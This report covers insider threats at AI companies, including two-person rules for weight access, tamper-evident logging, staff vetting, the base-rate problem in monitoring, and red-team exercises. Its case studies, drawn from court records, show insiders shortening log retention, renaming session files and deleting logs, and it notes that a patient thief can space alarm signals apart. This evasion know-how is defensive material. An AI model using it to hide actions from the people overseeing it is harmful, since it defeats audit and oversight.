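Anthropic, for example, reports a two-person rule for access to its AI model weights. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists the rule among more than 100 security controls and describes it as a practice that other security-conscious organisations already followed. ASL-3 is the company's name for a set of protections meant to stop most attackers from stealing its weights.

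An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that an attacker who takes over a single account can reach the weights. The company also requires extra reviews for some code changes and cryptographic signatures on every change in the repositories that hold weights and security systems. Its Claude models help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

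Software enforces the approval, so this is more than a written policy. But Anthropic's description omits the details that matter most for collusion: whether the requester can choose the approver, how many people may approve, and how often they refuse. Publishing the number of approvers and the share of requests they reject would tell customers a good deal and reveal little to attackers. The company also says it is still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some ways around its security measures existed when it wrote the report.

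Anthropic designed the ASL-3 protections to withstand what it calls basic insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or those working for a state. The two-person rule may therefore fail if an intelligence service recruits both people. The report also deals mainly with theft, so a customer worried about tampering would have to ask separately whether one employee can change a live system prompt alone.

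## Keeping logs that staff cannot quietly rewrite

Approvers forget what they signed and escorts change jobs, so a company that discovers a problem months later has to rely on its logs. An ordinary log is a file or a database table on a server, and whoever administers that server can usually change the log. A dishonest administrator can delete an entry, edit it to show a colleague's name, or pause recording while they act.

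A less obvious method is to shorten the retention period, which is how long the system keeps log entries. The system then deletes the evidence automatically. AWS's *Managing log retention* explains that customers of one of its log services can change this setting at any time, to as little as one day. Logs fill up drives and cost money to store, so administrators have good reasons to use all these functions, and a company can't simply remove them.

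### Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, an American maker of wireless equipment, and administered its AWS cloud. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he used his access to download gigabytes of confidential data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* describes how he altered the log retention policies to hide what he had done and renamed session files to make coworkers appear responsible.

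Ubiquiti then put him on the team repairing the damage. In January 2021, posing as an anonymous hacker, he demanded 50 bitcoin, worth about $1.9 million. Ubiquiti refused to pay, and he published some of the files.

A fault in his home internet connection led to his identification. He had hidden his IP address behind a virtual private network (VPN), which relays a user's traffic under its own address. The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* reports that his connection failed one night while he was copying code, and that a log captured his home IP address when it came back. He told the FBI that he hadn't used the VPN before the theft was discovered. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, records showed that he had bought it about six months before the theft. He then suggested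 that someone else must have used his PayPal account to buy it.

Sharp pleaded guilty in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution. Prosecutors haven't said how much evidence the shorter retention destroyed. The renamed files are more worrying, because they could have led Ubiquiti to dismiss an innocent person. Sharp was also on the team investigating the breach, so restricting the logs to that team wouldn't have protected them. Investigators should work on copies, and nobody who administers the affected system should be able to change the originals.

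Logs that outsiders can verify might also have helped Ubiquiti defend itself publicly. After the FBI searched his home, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and told reporters that an unknown hacker had gained full control of the company's AWS accounts. Ubiquiti's shares fell by about 20 per cent in two days, a loss of more than $4 billion.

### Chaining the entries

The simplest remedy is to send each entry, as soon as the server creates it, to a separate store where the server's administrators have no accounts. Write-once storage makes that store safer because it blocks anyone from deleting entries or shortening their retention before a fixed date. The company may also want to detect tampering by whoever runs the store. A tamper-evident log makes this possible because any later change or deletion leaves a mismatch that others can find.

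The basic technique is a hash chain. The system hashes the first entry, then calculates each later hash from the new entry and the previous hash. If *e* is an entry, *h* its hash and *H* the hash function, the rule is *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ). An administrator who edits entry 3 changes its hash and every later hash.

The hash chain offers no protection against an administrator who can replace all the hashes. An ordinary computer can recalculate a million of them in seconds, and the new chain will be consistent. Someone else therefore has to keep a copy of a recent hash, which takes up only 32 bytes. An auditor who saved yesterday's hash can tell whether anyone has since changed an entry made before it.

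In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a way to protect old log entries even after an attacker takes over the machine that writes them. The machine starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted computer elsewhere. For the first entry, it uses the key to calculate an authentication code, a short number that nobody can produce without the key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key. It repeats these steps for each new entry.

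Suppose an attacker takes over just after entry 500. They find key 501 and can write whatever they like from then on. They can't forge entry 480, because they would have to reverse the hash function to recover its key. If they delete entries 481 to 500, they can't write replacements with the right codes, so the deletion leaves a gap in the log. The trusted computer can check every entry because it has the first key and can compute the rest from it.

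The method depends on the machine erasing its old keys, but a backup or a saved copy of its memory may still contain them. Anyone who obtains the first key can forge the entire log. The trusted computer should therefore belong to a team that has no part in running the AI service.

### An eight-entry tree

An auditor may need nearly a billion hashes, or about 32 gigabytes, to confirm that an early entry belongs to a chain of a billion entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how to use such trees for tamper-evident logs that keep growing.

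A toy hash function shows how the tree works. It combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the hashes of eight log entries are 12, 45, 31, 18, 77, 20, 59 and 65. The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so its hash is 51. The other pairs give 19, 71 and 32. Combining these four numbers in pairs gives 86 and 37, which combine into a single number, 17, called the root.

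An administrator now rewrites entry 3, and its hash changes from 31 to 90:

| Level of the tree | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries | 12, 45, 31, 18, 77, 20, 59, 65 | 12, 45, **90**, 18, 77, 20, 59, 65 |
| Pairs | 51, 19, 71, 32 | 51, **96**, 71, 32 |
| Groups of four | 86, 37 | **25**, 37 |
| Root | 17 | **34** |

Four numbers change, one on each level. An auditor who saved the old root can see that the new one is different without reading any entries.

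The tree can also prove that an entry is in the log, which is called a proof of inclusion. Suppose an auditor has the original entry 3 and the original root, 17. The company supplies three hashes:

1. The hash of entry 4, which is 18. The auditor hashes entry 3, gets 31, and combines 31 with 18 to get 19.
2. The hash of entries 1 and 2, which is 51. Combined with 19, it gives 86.
3. The hash of entries 5 to 8, which is 37. Combined with 86, it gives 17, the root.

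The toy function has only 100 possible results, so a forger could quickly find a false entry with the right hash. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible results, far too many for a forger to do the same.

Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Three hashes are enough for eight entries, 10 for 1,024, 20 for about a million and 30 for about a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, a proof for one entry in a billion-entry log is about 960 bytes.

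A proof of consistency shows that the company has only added to the log since the last check. Suppose the auditor saved a root of 55 when the log had six entries. That root combined 86 (the hash of entries 1 to 4) and 71 (the hash of entries 5 and 6). The log now has eight entries and a root of 17. The company supplies 86, 71 and 32, where 32 is the hash of the two new entries. The auditor combines 86 with 71 to get the old root, then 71 with 32 to get 37, and 86 with 37 to get the new root. The same hashes produce both roots, so the first six entries can't have changed. With a real hash function, a company that had rewritten entry 3 in the meantime couldn't find numbers that pass both tests.

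### Outside witnesses

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs. It could show its auditor one in which an engineer opened a customer's data, and show the customer another in which nobody did. Each log would be consistent with its own earlier versions. The auditor and the customer would discover the trick only by comparing the logs' roots, which they may never do.

Outside witnesses make the comparison routine. The operator sends each new root to every witness with a proof of consistency. If the proof is correct, the witness signs the root and stores it. Readers of the log accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. With five witnesses and a rule that three must sign, two conflicting logs of the same length need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to cheat by signing both. If four must sign, at least three would have to cheat, but the operator can't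 get a root accepted when two witnesses are offline.

The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested. An AI company can't publish its maintenance log this way, but it doesn't have to, because the witnesses need only the roots and the proofs. The company should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who received a hash as part of a proof could guess the text of a short entry and check the guess against the hash.

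A customer, an auditing firm or a university could act as a witness at little cost. Another department of the same company is a weaker choice because one chief executive can give orders to both departments.

Witnesses protect only the entries that the latest signed root covers. If the company sends a root every hour, a dishonest administrator has up to an hour to alter a new entry before anyone outside can notice.

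### The Akhter brothers

An hour can be far too long. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, brothers who both had earlier convictions for computer crime, worked for a Washington contractor that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. The company fired them on 18 February 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what prosecutors say happened next:

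| Time | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | The company dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's account |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb, who is still connected, locks other users out of an agency's database and deletes it |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs of database servers after deleting databases |
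| 5:44 p.m. | He asks how to clear all event and application logs on a Windows server |
| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end, after about 96 databases |
| 6:22 p.m. | He starts to copy about 1,805 files from a work laptop to a USB drive |

Three days later, according to the indictment, an accomplice reinstalled the operating systems on both brothers' work laptops, which wiped them.

The first question to the AI tool about logs came three minutes after the first deletion. An hourly copy of the logs might therefore have missed the start of the attack, but a copy sent off the server within a second would have been out of reach before he typed the question. Prosecutors allege that the brothers deleted event logs, but the indictment still times the main events to the minute and quotes both questions to the AI tool. Enough evidence evidently survived, though the indictment doesn't specify where.

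Better logs wouldn't have saved the databases, since the alleged figures imply that Muneeb deleted one every 35 seconds on average. The company would have prevented the deletions if it had ended his session when it disabled his brother's account.

The brothers' cases then diverged. Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The wire fraud counts concerned a separate scheme to use stolen passwords to get into people's email and other accounts.

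Sohaib signed a plea agreement and a statement of facts on the same day, but when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty of his own choosing, he answered "no". He later decided to represent himself. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia allowed prosecutors to show the jury a redacted version of the signed statement.

In May the jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. His sentencing was due on 9 September. The department's case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but not which brother it is for. As of early December, no sentence seems to have been announced for either brother.

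### Missing, false and unread entries

Even if it works perfectly, a hash tree protects only the entries added to it. A server can't record a technician removing a drive while the server is switched off, or a command that someone runs while logging is disabled. Numbering the entries reveals deletions, but not events that were never logged.

The company can find some of these gaps by comparing records from independent systems. If the access system granted 60 maintenance sessions in a month, there should be 60 recordings of commands. If the door lock records show that someone entered the server room on a day with no repair ticket, somebody should find out why. Each server can also write a short entry every minute to confirm that recording is still on. If the entries stop for five minutes, somebody should investigate, even though the cause may be a network fault.

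A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. If Sharp's false session names had gone into one from the start, every proof would have checked out and the log would still have pointed to his coworkers. The person doing the work should therefore have no control over the name in the entry. A separate gateway that all maintenance commands pass through can take the name from the hardware key used to log in. If the key is stolen, however, the gateway will still record its owner's name. An investigator should treat the name as evidence of whose login was used, and look for other evidence of who was typing.

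Honest mistakes stay in the log too. An engineer who enters the wrong ticket number has to add a correction, because nobody can edit the original. This is a small nuisance, but staff need a quick way to make corrections, or they will stop making them.

Someone also has to see the evidence in time. Google logged Linwei Ding's uploads but took 19 months to find the first one. Automatic alerts can shorten such delays. The proofs also need checking, because a tree that nobody verifies protects against tampering no better than an ordinary file. A program can check them every few minutes, and one consistency proof covers all the earlier entries.

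### What to record about AI maintenance

A general server log might record only that an administrator account changed a file. This isn't enough to find out who changed a chatbot's instructions, whether they had permission and which users received the altered answers. For a change to a system prompt, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
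| Number and time | 48,211, at 14:02:07 | Whether an entry is missing |
| Person and device | Engineer 212, own hardware key, laptop 88 | Whose login was in use |
| Employer and location | Contractor, Dublin | Whom to call to suspend the person |
| Reason | Ticket 9034, opened by a customer | Whether a real task required the access |
| Second person | Approver 57, assigned at random | Who else examined the change |
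| Target | System prompt of the public chat service | Which users it could affect |
| Action and result | Replaced the file, succeeded | What happened, including failed attempts |
| Hashes before and after | Two SHA-256 hashes | Which version to restore |
| Data read or sent | 6 kilobytes | Whether the person copied something large |
| Customer content opened | None | Whether to notify a customer |

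The Pentagon's rule on escorted maintenance requires several of these fields. An AI company should add the hashes because a file name such as "prompt-final" may refer to a dozen versions. It should also attach the hashes of the current prompt, filters and weights to its record of each answer. If someone later finds a bad prompt, the company can list the answers that came from it.

Log entries for an AI agent's work need two more fields, one for the agent's identity and one for the person or system that started the agent. Each of the agent's tool calls should have its own entry, since one instruction from an engineer may lead to hundreds of actions. The company should also record the full text of any instructions staff give to an AI maintenance tool, because these instructions are in effect commands.

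Passwords and tokens should never go into the log. The company can delete a token written to an ordinary file by mistake, but an append-only log keeps it for years. The gateway should remove secrets before it writes each entry, and the company should cancel any that get through.

### The privacy of users and staff

The two questions to the AI tool in the Akhter case show why investigators want people's prompts. But nearly all prompts come from people who have done nothing wrong, and many contain medical worries, legal problems or trade secrets. A maintenance log rarely needs to include the text of a conversation. To record that an engineer opened one, it is enough to log the conversation's reference number and the reason for opening it.

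Leaving out the text also makes the log far smaller. If staff and their tools make 10,000 one-kilobyte entries a day, the log grows by less than four gigabytes a year, while the answers from a text service with 100 million users would take up about 1,100 terabytes. The company can easily afford to keep the log for several years, with copies in two or three places.

It may still need some conversations to trace faults or investigate abuse. These belong in a separate store with a short retention period, such as 30 days. Two or three years seems a sensible minimum for the maintenance log itself, because a theft can go unnoticed for as long as Ding's did.

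A company can keep tamper-evident logs and still honor a user's request to delete their data, even though removing a log entry would break the tree. It encrypts each conversation with a separate key and puts only the hash of the encrypted text in the log. To delete the conversation, it destroys the key and every readable copy. The hash stays, so the proofs still work, but nobody can recover the text from it. An investigator can later prove that an engineer opened the conversation, but not what the engineer read. This tradeoff is probably right for most customers, since the alternative is to keep everyone's conversations in case one of them becomes evidence.

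Staff lose privacy too. A recording of someone's screen or keystrokes can capture their passwords, a message to their doctor or a complaint about their manager. Even a list of logins shows when they start work, how long they take for lunch and how often they are ill.

The company can reduce the intrusion by recording only privileged sessions. Suppose 400 engineers each work 160 hours a month, and the company grants 60 two-hour maintenance sessions in that month. Those sessions take up 120 of 64,000 working hours, or less than 0.2 per cent. Just-in-time access makes this possible, because with standing access any hour could be privileged and the company would have to record them all.

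Engineers should know what the company records and how long it keeps the recordings. Anyone who wants to open a recording should have to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the log should show who opened it, because colleagues may snoop on staff just as engineers may snoop on customers. The company should also refuse to give managers the recordings for performance reviews, because engineers who expect their boss to judge them on their pauses will try to do more of their work where it isn't recorded.

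## Vetting and monitoring staff with privileged access

Companies vet people to judge beforehand who might misuse their access, and monitor them to catch misuse while it is happening. Most of the difficulties with both come from having to find a few dishonest people among many honest ones.

### What background checks reveal

According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), most technology companies use commercial background checks, which typically cover only criminal records and past employment. These checks are cheap and sometimes useful, since some people, such as the Akhter brothers, already have convictions when they take their jobs. But a criminal records search misses people who have committed crimes without being caught.

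A background check assumes that applicants are who they claim to be. North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A check on a stolen identity returns the victim's clean record. Some operatives relied on "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps company laptops running so that the workers appear to be in the United States. An employer can stop most such applicants by meeting each new hire in person and comparing their face with their passport photo.

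Vetting for a US government clearance goes much further. Investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. Applicants fill in long forms, give fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph test. Those who lie can lose the job and face legal consequences. Many of the questions are about leverage, such as heavy debts that make someone easier to bribe or secrets that make them easier to blackmail.

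| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial check at hiring | Convictions and invented jobs | First-time offenders and stolen identities |
| Government clearance | Debts, foreign contacts and lies on the forms | People who turn dishonest later, or whom a recruiter deceives |
| Repeated checks | New debts, travel and contacts | Resentment that leaves no record, and anything too recent |

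John Walker and Edward Snowden both held clearances, so a clearance does not guarantee that someone will not betray their employer. But these cases do not show that clearances are useless, because nobody knows how many spies the process rejected or deterred from applying.

Any check also goes out of date. If a company repeats its checks every five years, a debt that begins at a random time goes undetected for two and a half years on average. Yearly checks cut this to six months. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before his first upload, so even a thorough investigation when he was hired might have found nothing.

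### Clearances for AI companies

Gekker and colleagues based their priorities for AI security on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. Adapting government background checks for AI staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, where confidential computing ranked fourth. The experts evidently saw vetting as a worthwhile supplement to technical controls.

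Gekker and colleagues describe two ways the government could vet AI researchers in sensitive jobs. It could extend its own clearances to them, and the company would employ specialist security officers to run the programme. Or it could carry out only selected parts of the investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a formal clearance.

A lighter government check seems better than a full clearance for most maintenance staff. It covers intelligence files, where a company most needs the government's help because it can't search them itself, and it can leave out the questions about therapy and drinking. A full clearance also lets staff read classified warnings about who is targeting the company, which a few people on the security team need to do but an engineer who restarts servers doesn't.

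The paper also proposes internal clearances with several levels, for contractors as well as employees. A person's level has to match the most sensitive thing they can reach, and the company rechecks them periodically or when their access changes significantly. An engineer would need a new check before moving from the public chat service to the weights store. Least privilege still applies within each level, so people get only the access their work requires.

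These proposals are based on expert judgement and a few cases, and the paper does not estimate how many thefts vetting would prevent. One of its main examples, Ding's theft "for the benefit of China", is also weaker now that the espionage counts no longer stand.

The legal basis for vetting is also unsettled. Gekker and colleagues want legislation that sets out which AI companies must vet their staff, how the government enforces this, and how it protects the trade secrets that companies share with it. Until such a law passes, a company can ask applicants to consent to a deeper private check, but that check doesn't have the legal force of a government investigation.

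### Watching logins, files and rooms

Monitoring software usually learns what is normal for each person and their colleagues, then raises an alarm when something changes. It compares the time, place and device of each login, and checks how many files a person opens and whether they have used those files before. Badge readers and cameras provide similar information about access to rooms.

These records are particularly useful when they contradict each other. Comparing badge scans with login locations might have revealed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge while Ding was abroad.

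Maintenance staff are hard to monitor with software that flags unusual behavior because their normal work is irregular. An on-call engineer may log in at 3 a.m., open unfamiliar files and enter a room for the first time because one server has failed. The software should compare each action with the repair tickets. Opening a weights file without a ticket is suspicious at any hour, while reading an error log at night usually isn't.

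### The problem of false alarms

Suppose a company has 2,000 privileged staff, and one of them steals something each year. Its monitoring software has a 90 per cent chance of catching the thief and a 1 per cent chance each month of raising a false alarm about each honest person. In a year, it produces about 240 false alarms (2,000 × 12 × 0.01) and an average of 0.9 true ones, so about one alarm in 268 is real.

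Monitoring software faces a base-rate problem. When thieves are very rare, most of its alarms are false even if it is fairly accurate, because nearly everyone it checks is honest.

The workload is manageable. At four hours each, 240 false alarms take 960 hours, or about half a year for one investigator. The greater danger is that an investigator who has found nothing in 200 cases will stop looking carefully. False alarms also harm honest staff. If the alarms fall at random, each honest staff member has an 11 per cent chance of triggering at least one in a year and a 45 per cent chance over five years.

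The company can reduce false alarms by waiting for two independent signals in the same month, such as an unusual download and a visit to a room where the person has no work. If each signal has the same error rates as before, an honest person has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering both in a given month.

| When the company investigates | False alarms a year | Thieves caught a year | Share of alarms that are real |
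|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 240 | 0.90 | 0.4% |
| Either of two signals | 478 | 0.99 | 0.2% |
| Both signals, if independent | 2.4 | 0.81 | 25% |
| Both signals, with a correlation of 0.1 | 26 | 0.81 | 3% |
| All three signals, if independent | 0.02 | 0.73 | 97% |

Calculating with odds gives the same result. The odds that a particular person is that year's thief and is stealing in a given month are about 1 to 24,000. A thief is 90 times as likely as an honest person to trigger a signal (0.9 ÷ 0.01), so one signal raises the odds to about 1 to 267. A second raises them to about 1 to 3, and a third to about 30 to 1.

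However, requiring two signals raises the chance of missing the thief from 10 to 19 per cent, and requiring three raises it to 27 per cent. A patient thief can also keep the signals from coinciding by downloading files in March and visiting the room in May. The company can reduce this problem by counting each signal for several months, but honest people then have longer to collect two by chance.

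Signals are rarely independent. An engineer called out at 3 a.m. may trigger all three at once. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises the number of false alarms from 2.4 to 26 a year, so combining a login alarm with a file alarm from the same repair prevents far fewer false alarms than it would if the signals were independent. The company should choose signals with different innocent causes.

Making one signal more precise may work better than adding another. If comparing staff's actions with their work tickets cuts the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent a month, that signal alone produces only 12 false alarms a year and still catches 90 per cent of thieves. The company can also plant decoys, such as a file labelled as model weights that nobody needs to open for their job. Neither method requires the company to read people's messages or guess their mood.

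Reducing the number of privileged staff from 2,000 to 200 cuts false alarms from 240 to 24, few enough for an investigator to examine properly. Each alarm is no more likely to be real, unless the people who remain are more likely to steal.

### How often insiders steal

The calculation assumes one thief a year among 2,000 people, and nobody knows whether that rate is right. AI companies have no dedicated system for pooling incident reports, and Gekker and colleagues warn that public disclosures cover only a fraction of attacks, particularly those on valuable targets.

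Public cases give at best a minimum rate of theft. If five AI companies each had 2,000 privileged staff for five years, that would be 50,000 staff-years. If two thieves became publicly known in that time, the known rate would be one per 25,000 staff-years. The true rate could still be one per 2,000 if 92 per cent of thefts stayed hidden. If the true rate is one per 25,000, the company in the example would get one true alarm about every 14 years, along with more than 3,300 false ones.

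Surveys by security vendors, which tend to suggest that insider incidents are common, are a poor guide to the true rate. The vendors sell products that protect against insiders, so they benefit from alarming results. Even an honest survey can mislead if companies that have had an incident are more likely to reply. If 10 per cent of companies had an incident last year, and those companies were five times as likely as the others to reply, the survey would report a figure of about 36 per cent.

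Whether a rate is per company or per employee also matters. If 60 per cent of companies with 5,000 employees report at least one incident in a year, that is consistent with only about one incident per 5,500 employees a year. Many of those incidents may be emails carelessly sent to the wrong address rather than theft.

A vendor's survey can help compare one year with the next if the questions and the mix of companies stay the same. A company should set its own alarms using its records of confirmed misuse and a count of how many people each alarm wrongly flagged.

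### The recording device at OpenAI

Searching rooms for forbidden objects avoids much of the base-rate problem that comes with looking for suspicious people. On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team sweeping an executive conference room in San Francisco for hidden surveillance equipment found a recording device. According to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026), the device was in a USB port on the back of a television, behind a small piece of toilet paper. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October.

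After the search exposed the device, investigators used monitoring to look for whoever had installed it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) dates the installation to about 28 September. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to enter it. The FBI also says he had asked a "productivity tool" about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives' meetings.

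Many honest engineers walk past conference rooms and ask where meetings are, so the two signals together might have justified a closer look but would have proved little. Investigators also allege that he asked a chatbot how to build and encrypt a recorder, but he used his wife's account, which a company's monitoring wouldn't normally cover.

On 5 October, he allegedly returned and looked behind the television. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security, which may be unfair because the device was already gone, the cameras were recording and OpenAI was coordinating his dismissal with the FBI. Still, the alleged return suggests that the restriction on the room depended on people obeying it. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on access to sensitive information.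 OpenAI already had a rule in this case and needed a way to enforce it, such as a door that opens only for people on a list.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans in the room, and a microphone can record those discussions without access to a protected server. If a company sweeps such a room once a week, a device planted at a random time is there for three and a half days on average before the next sweep.

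Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

At first, the judge kept him in custody as a flight risk. Prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and had booked one-way tickets out of the country. They also said a Saudi military official had rebooked his wife's and son's flight. The defence replied that the official was his wife's brother-in-law and she had left because of a visa problem.

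On 24 November, the judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) describes a defence motion saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished.

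The next day they asked the court to return him to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave the hearing date as 3 December, and no outcome seems to have been reported by 5 December.

### Suspicion by nationality

The government's announcement of the arrest began its headline with Alfozan's nationality and quoted the director of national intelligence on "foreign threats". The charge does not allege spying. Foreign colleagues who read such announcements have good reason to worry that their employer will treat them as suspects too.

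Concern about foreign governments has some basis. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the U.S. Department of Justice accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials non-public information about users, including dissidents. A jury convicted one of them, Abouammo, in 2022. A government can also threaten an employee's relatives who still live within its reach.

But nationality is a very poor signal. Suppose 300 of the company's 2,000 privileged staff come from countries that worry its security team, and each is five times as likely to steal as a colleague from elsewhere. That ratio is invented and probably too high. If there is one theft a year, each member of the group has a one in 640 chance of being that year's thief, and the other 1,700 people would commit 53 per cent of thefts.

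A company should ask all staff, including citizens, about the same specific things, such as undisclosed payments or requests for information from a foreign official. It should also check its monitoring alarms for bias. If staff from one country make up 15 per cent of the workforce but trigger 40 per cent of the alarms, the software may be flagging calls home or family visits.

### Psychological data and lost recruits

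Asking staff about their mental health can make security worse. An engineer who expects an employer to ask about therapy may avoid getting help, and untreated distress could make them easier to manipulate. Software that claims to detect resentment from the tone of messages can also deter people from seeking help, and it has to pick out one thief among 2,000 people who sometimes complain about work. A company loses little by leaving out both, because actions such as opening files without a ticket are better evidence of an insider threat.

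When a company needs deeper checks, an outside body can hold the details and tell the company only whether the person is suitable. Rejected applicants should be able to learn the reason and challenge mistakes, unless revealing the reason would expose a secret source.

Good candidates may also refuse to undergo such vetting. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people. It is best to vet a few people deeply. If an investigation wrongly rejects 2 per cent of honest people, applying it to 2,000 staff loses 40 of them, but applying it to the 50 who work directly with the weights loses one. Restricted tools and just-in-time access make this possible by limiting how many people work directly with the weights.

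### Whistleblowers and access to monitoring data

Someone gathering evidence that a model is dangerous may look just like a thief to monitoring software, because they open files outside their usual work, save copies and contact people outside the company. Suppose that each year five employees prepare such a complaint and one steals, and the software flags 90% of each group. It will flag, on average, 4.5 whistleblowers and 0.9 thieves a year. Staff who know they are likely to be flagged may keep quiet, even if the company never intends to punish whistleblowers.

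Staff therefore need a way to report safety problems without the monitoring team seeing the reports. They could use their own phones to contact an outside lawyer or ombudsman, who would have authority to request documents from the company so that employees don't have to copy them. The company should also promise in writing not to search its monitoring data for staff contact with regulators. None of this permits anyone to take model weights, because a complaint about a model's behaviour hardly ever requires a copy of the model.

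The same channel can help staff whom a criminal or foreign official has approached, as long as they don't automatically lose their jobs for reporting it. While it investigates, the company can move them to work without privileged access at the same pay.

Limiting who sees the monitoring data protects honest staff. Analysts can work with ID numbers instead of names, and reveal a name only after a second person outside the employee's management agrees. If analysts can use tickets and shift schedules to explain 90 per cent of the 240 false alarms, only 24 honest people a year have their names revealed. The company should delete explained alarms after a short period and keep them out of personnel files. Otherwise, an engineer who often works nights could build up a record that makes routine work look suspicious.

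## Testing the controls and judging companies' promises

A control can exist on paper for years without working. The NSA announced its two-person rule in 2013, and three years later auditors still found unlocked racks in its server rooms. A company can find such gaps sooner by asking a trusted person to misuse ordinary staff access against harmless targets and recording what happens. Delaney and colleagues argue that a company has the strongest case for relying on its controls when it regularly tests them with simulated attacks, because controls can fail in ways nobody foresaw.

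### Five exercises

Only a few people should know about an exercise beforehand, including a lawyer and someone who can stop it immediately. The staff whose job is to catch the tester shouldn't be among them.

The slowest exercise is probably the most revealing. The company places a tester in a real support job, through the same outsourcing firm and with the same training and tools as other support staff. After a few weeks, the tester tries to open dummy customers' records without a ticket, lift the ban on a dummy account and reset the login of an engineer who has agreed to take part. Some ways of doing this depend on habits, such as colleagues sharing a login on busy days, which a review of the tester's official permissions would miss.

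A company can plant a false ticket in minutes to test its staff. The ticket might report an imaginary fault on an inference server, so that an engineer who is in on the test can request administrator rights. Or it might ask the help desk to register a new security key for an engineer who is supposedly travelling. The company should record both whether staff refuse the request and whether they report it, because a refusal protects only one account unless a report warns everyone else.

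To simulate a theft of the weights, the company puts a file of random numbers in the protected store. The file is as large as the real weights and subject to the same rules. A tester with an ordinary maintenance account tries to send the file to another computer the company owns, and then to copy it to a drive in the server room.

Another tester tries to add a harmless instruction to a system prompt without approval, on servers that answer only dummy accounts. The tester tries editing the file directly, approving the change from a second account, using the emergency route and reinstalling an old signed version. In the last exercise, an administrator writes a marked log entry and deletes it, then tries to shorten the retention period and pause recording.

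| Exercise | Blocked if | Detected if | Target for response | What a pass does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester in a support job | No record opens without a ticket | The attempts raise an alert | Suspend the account within an hour | That agents would refuse a bribe |
| False ticket | Staff refuse the request | Staff report it | Warn other staff within an hour | That staff would question a request from a colleague's stolen account |
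| Transfer of dummy weights | Nothing leaves the store | The attempt raises an alert | End the session within minutes | That backups and running servers are equally safe |
| Unapproved prompt change | Servers refuse to load it | The hash check raises an alert | Restore the approved version within minutes | That reviewers would reject a harmful change submitted properly |
| Deleted log entry | The store refuses the deletion | The attempt raises an alert, or the next proof fails | Recover the entry from a copy within an hour | That the system records everything it should |

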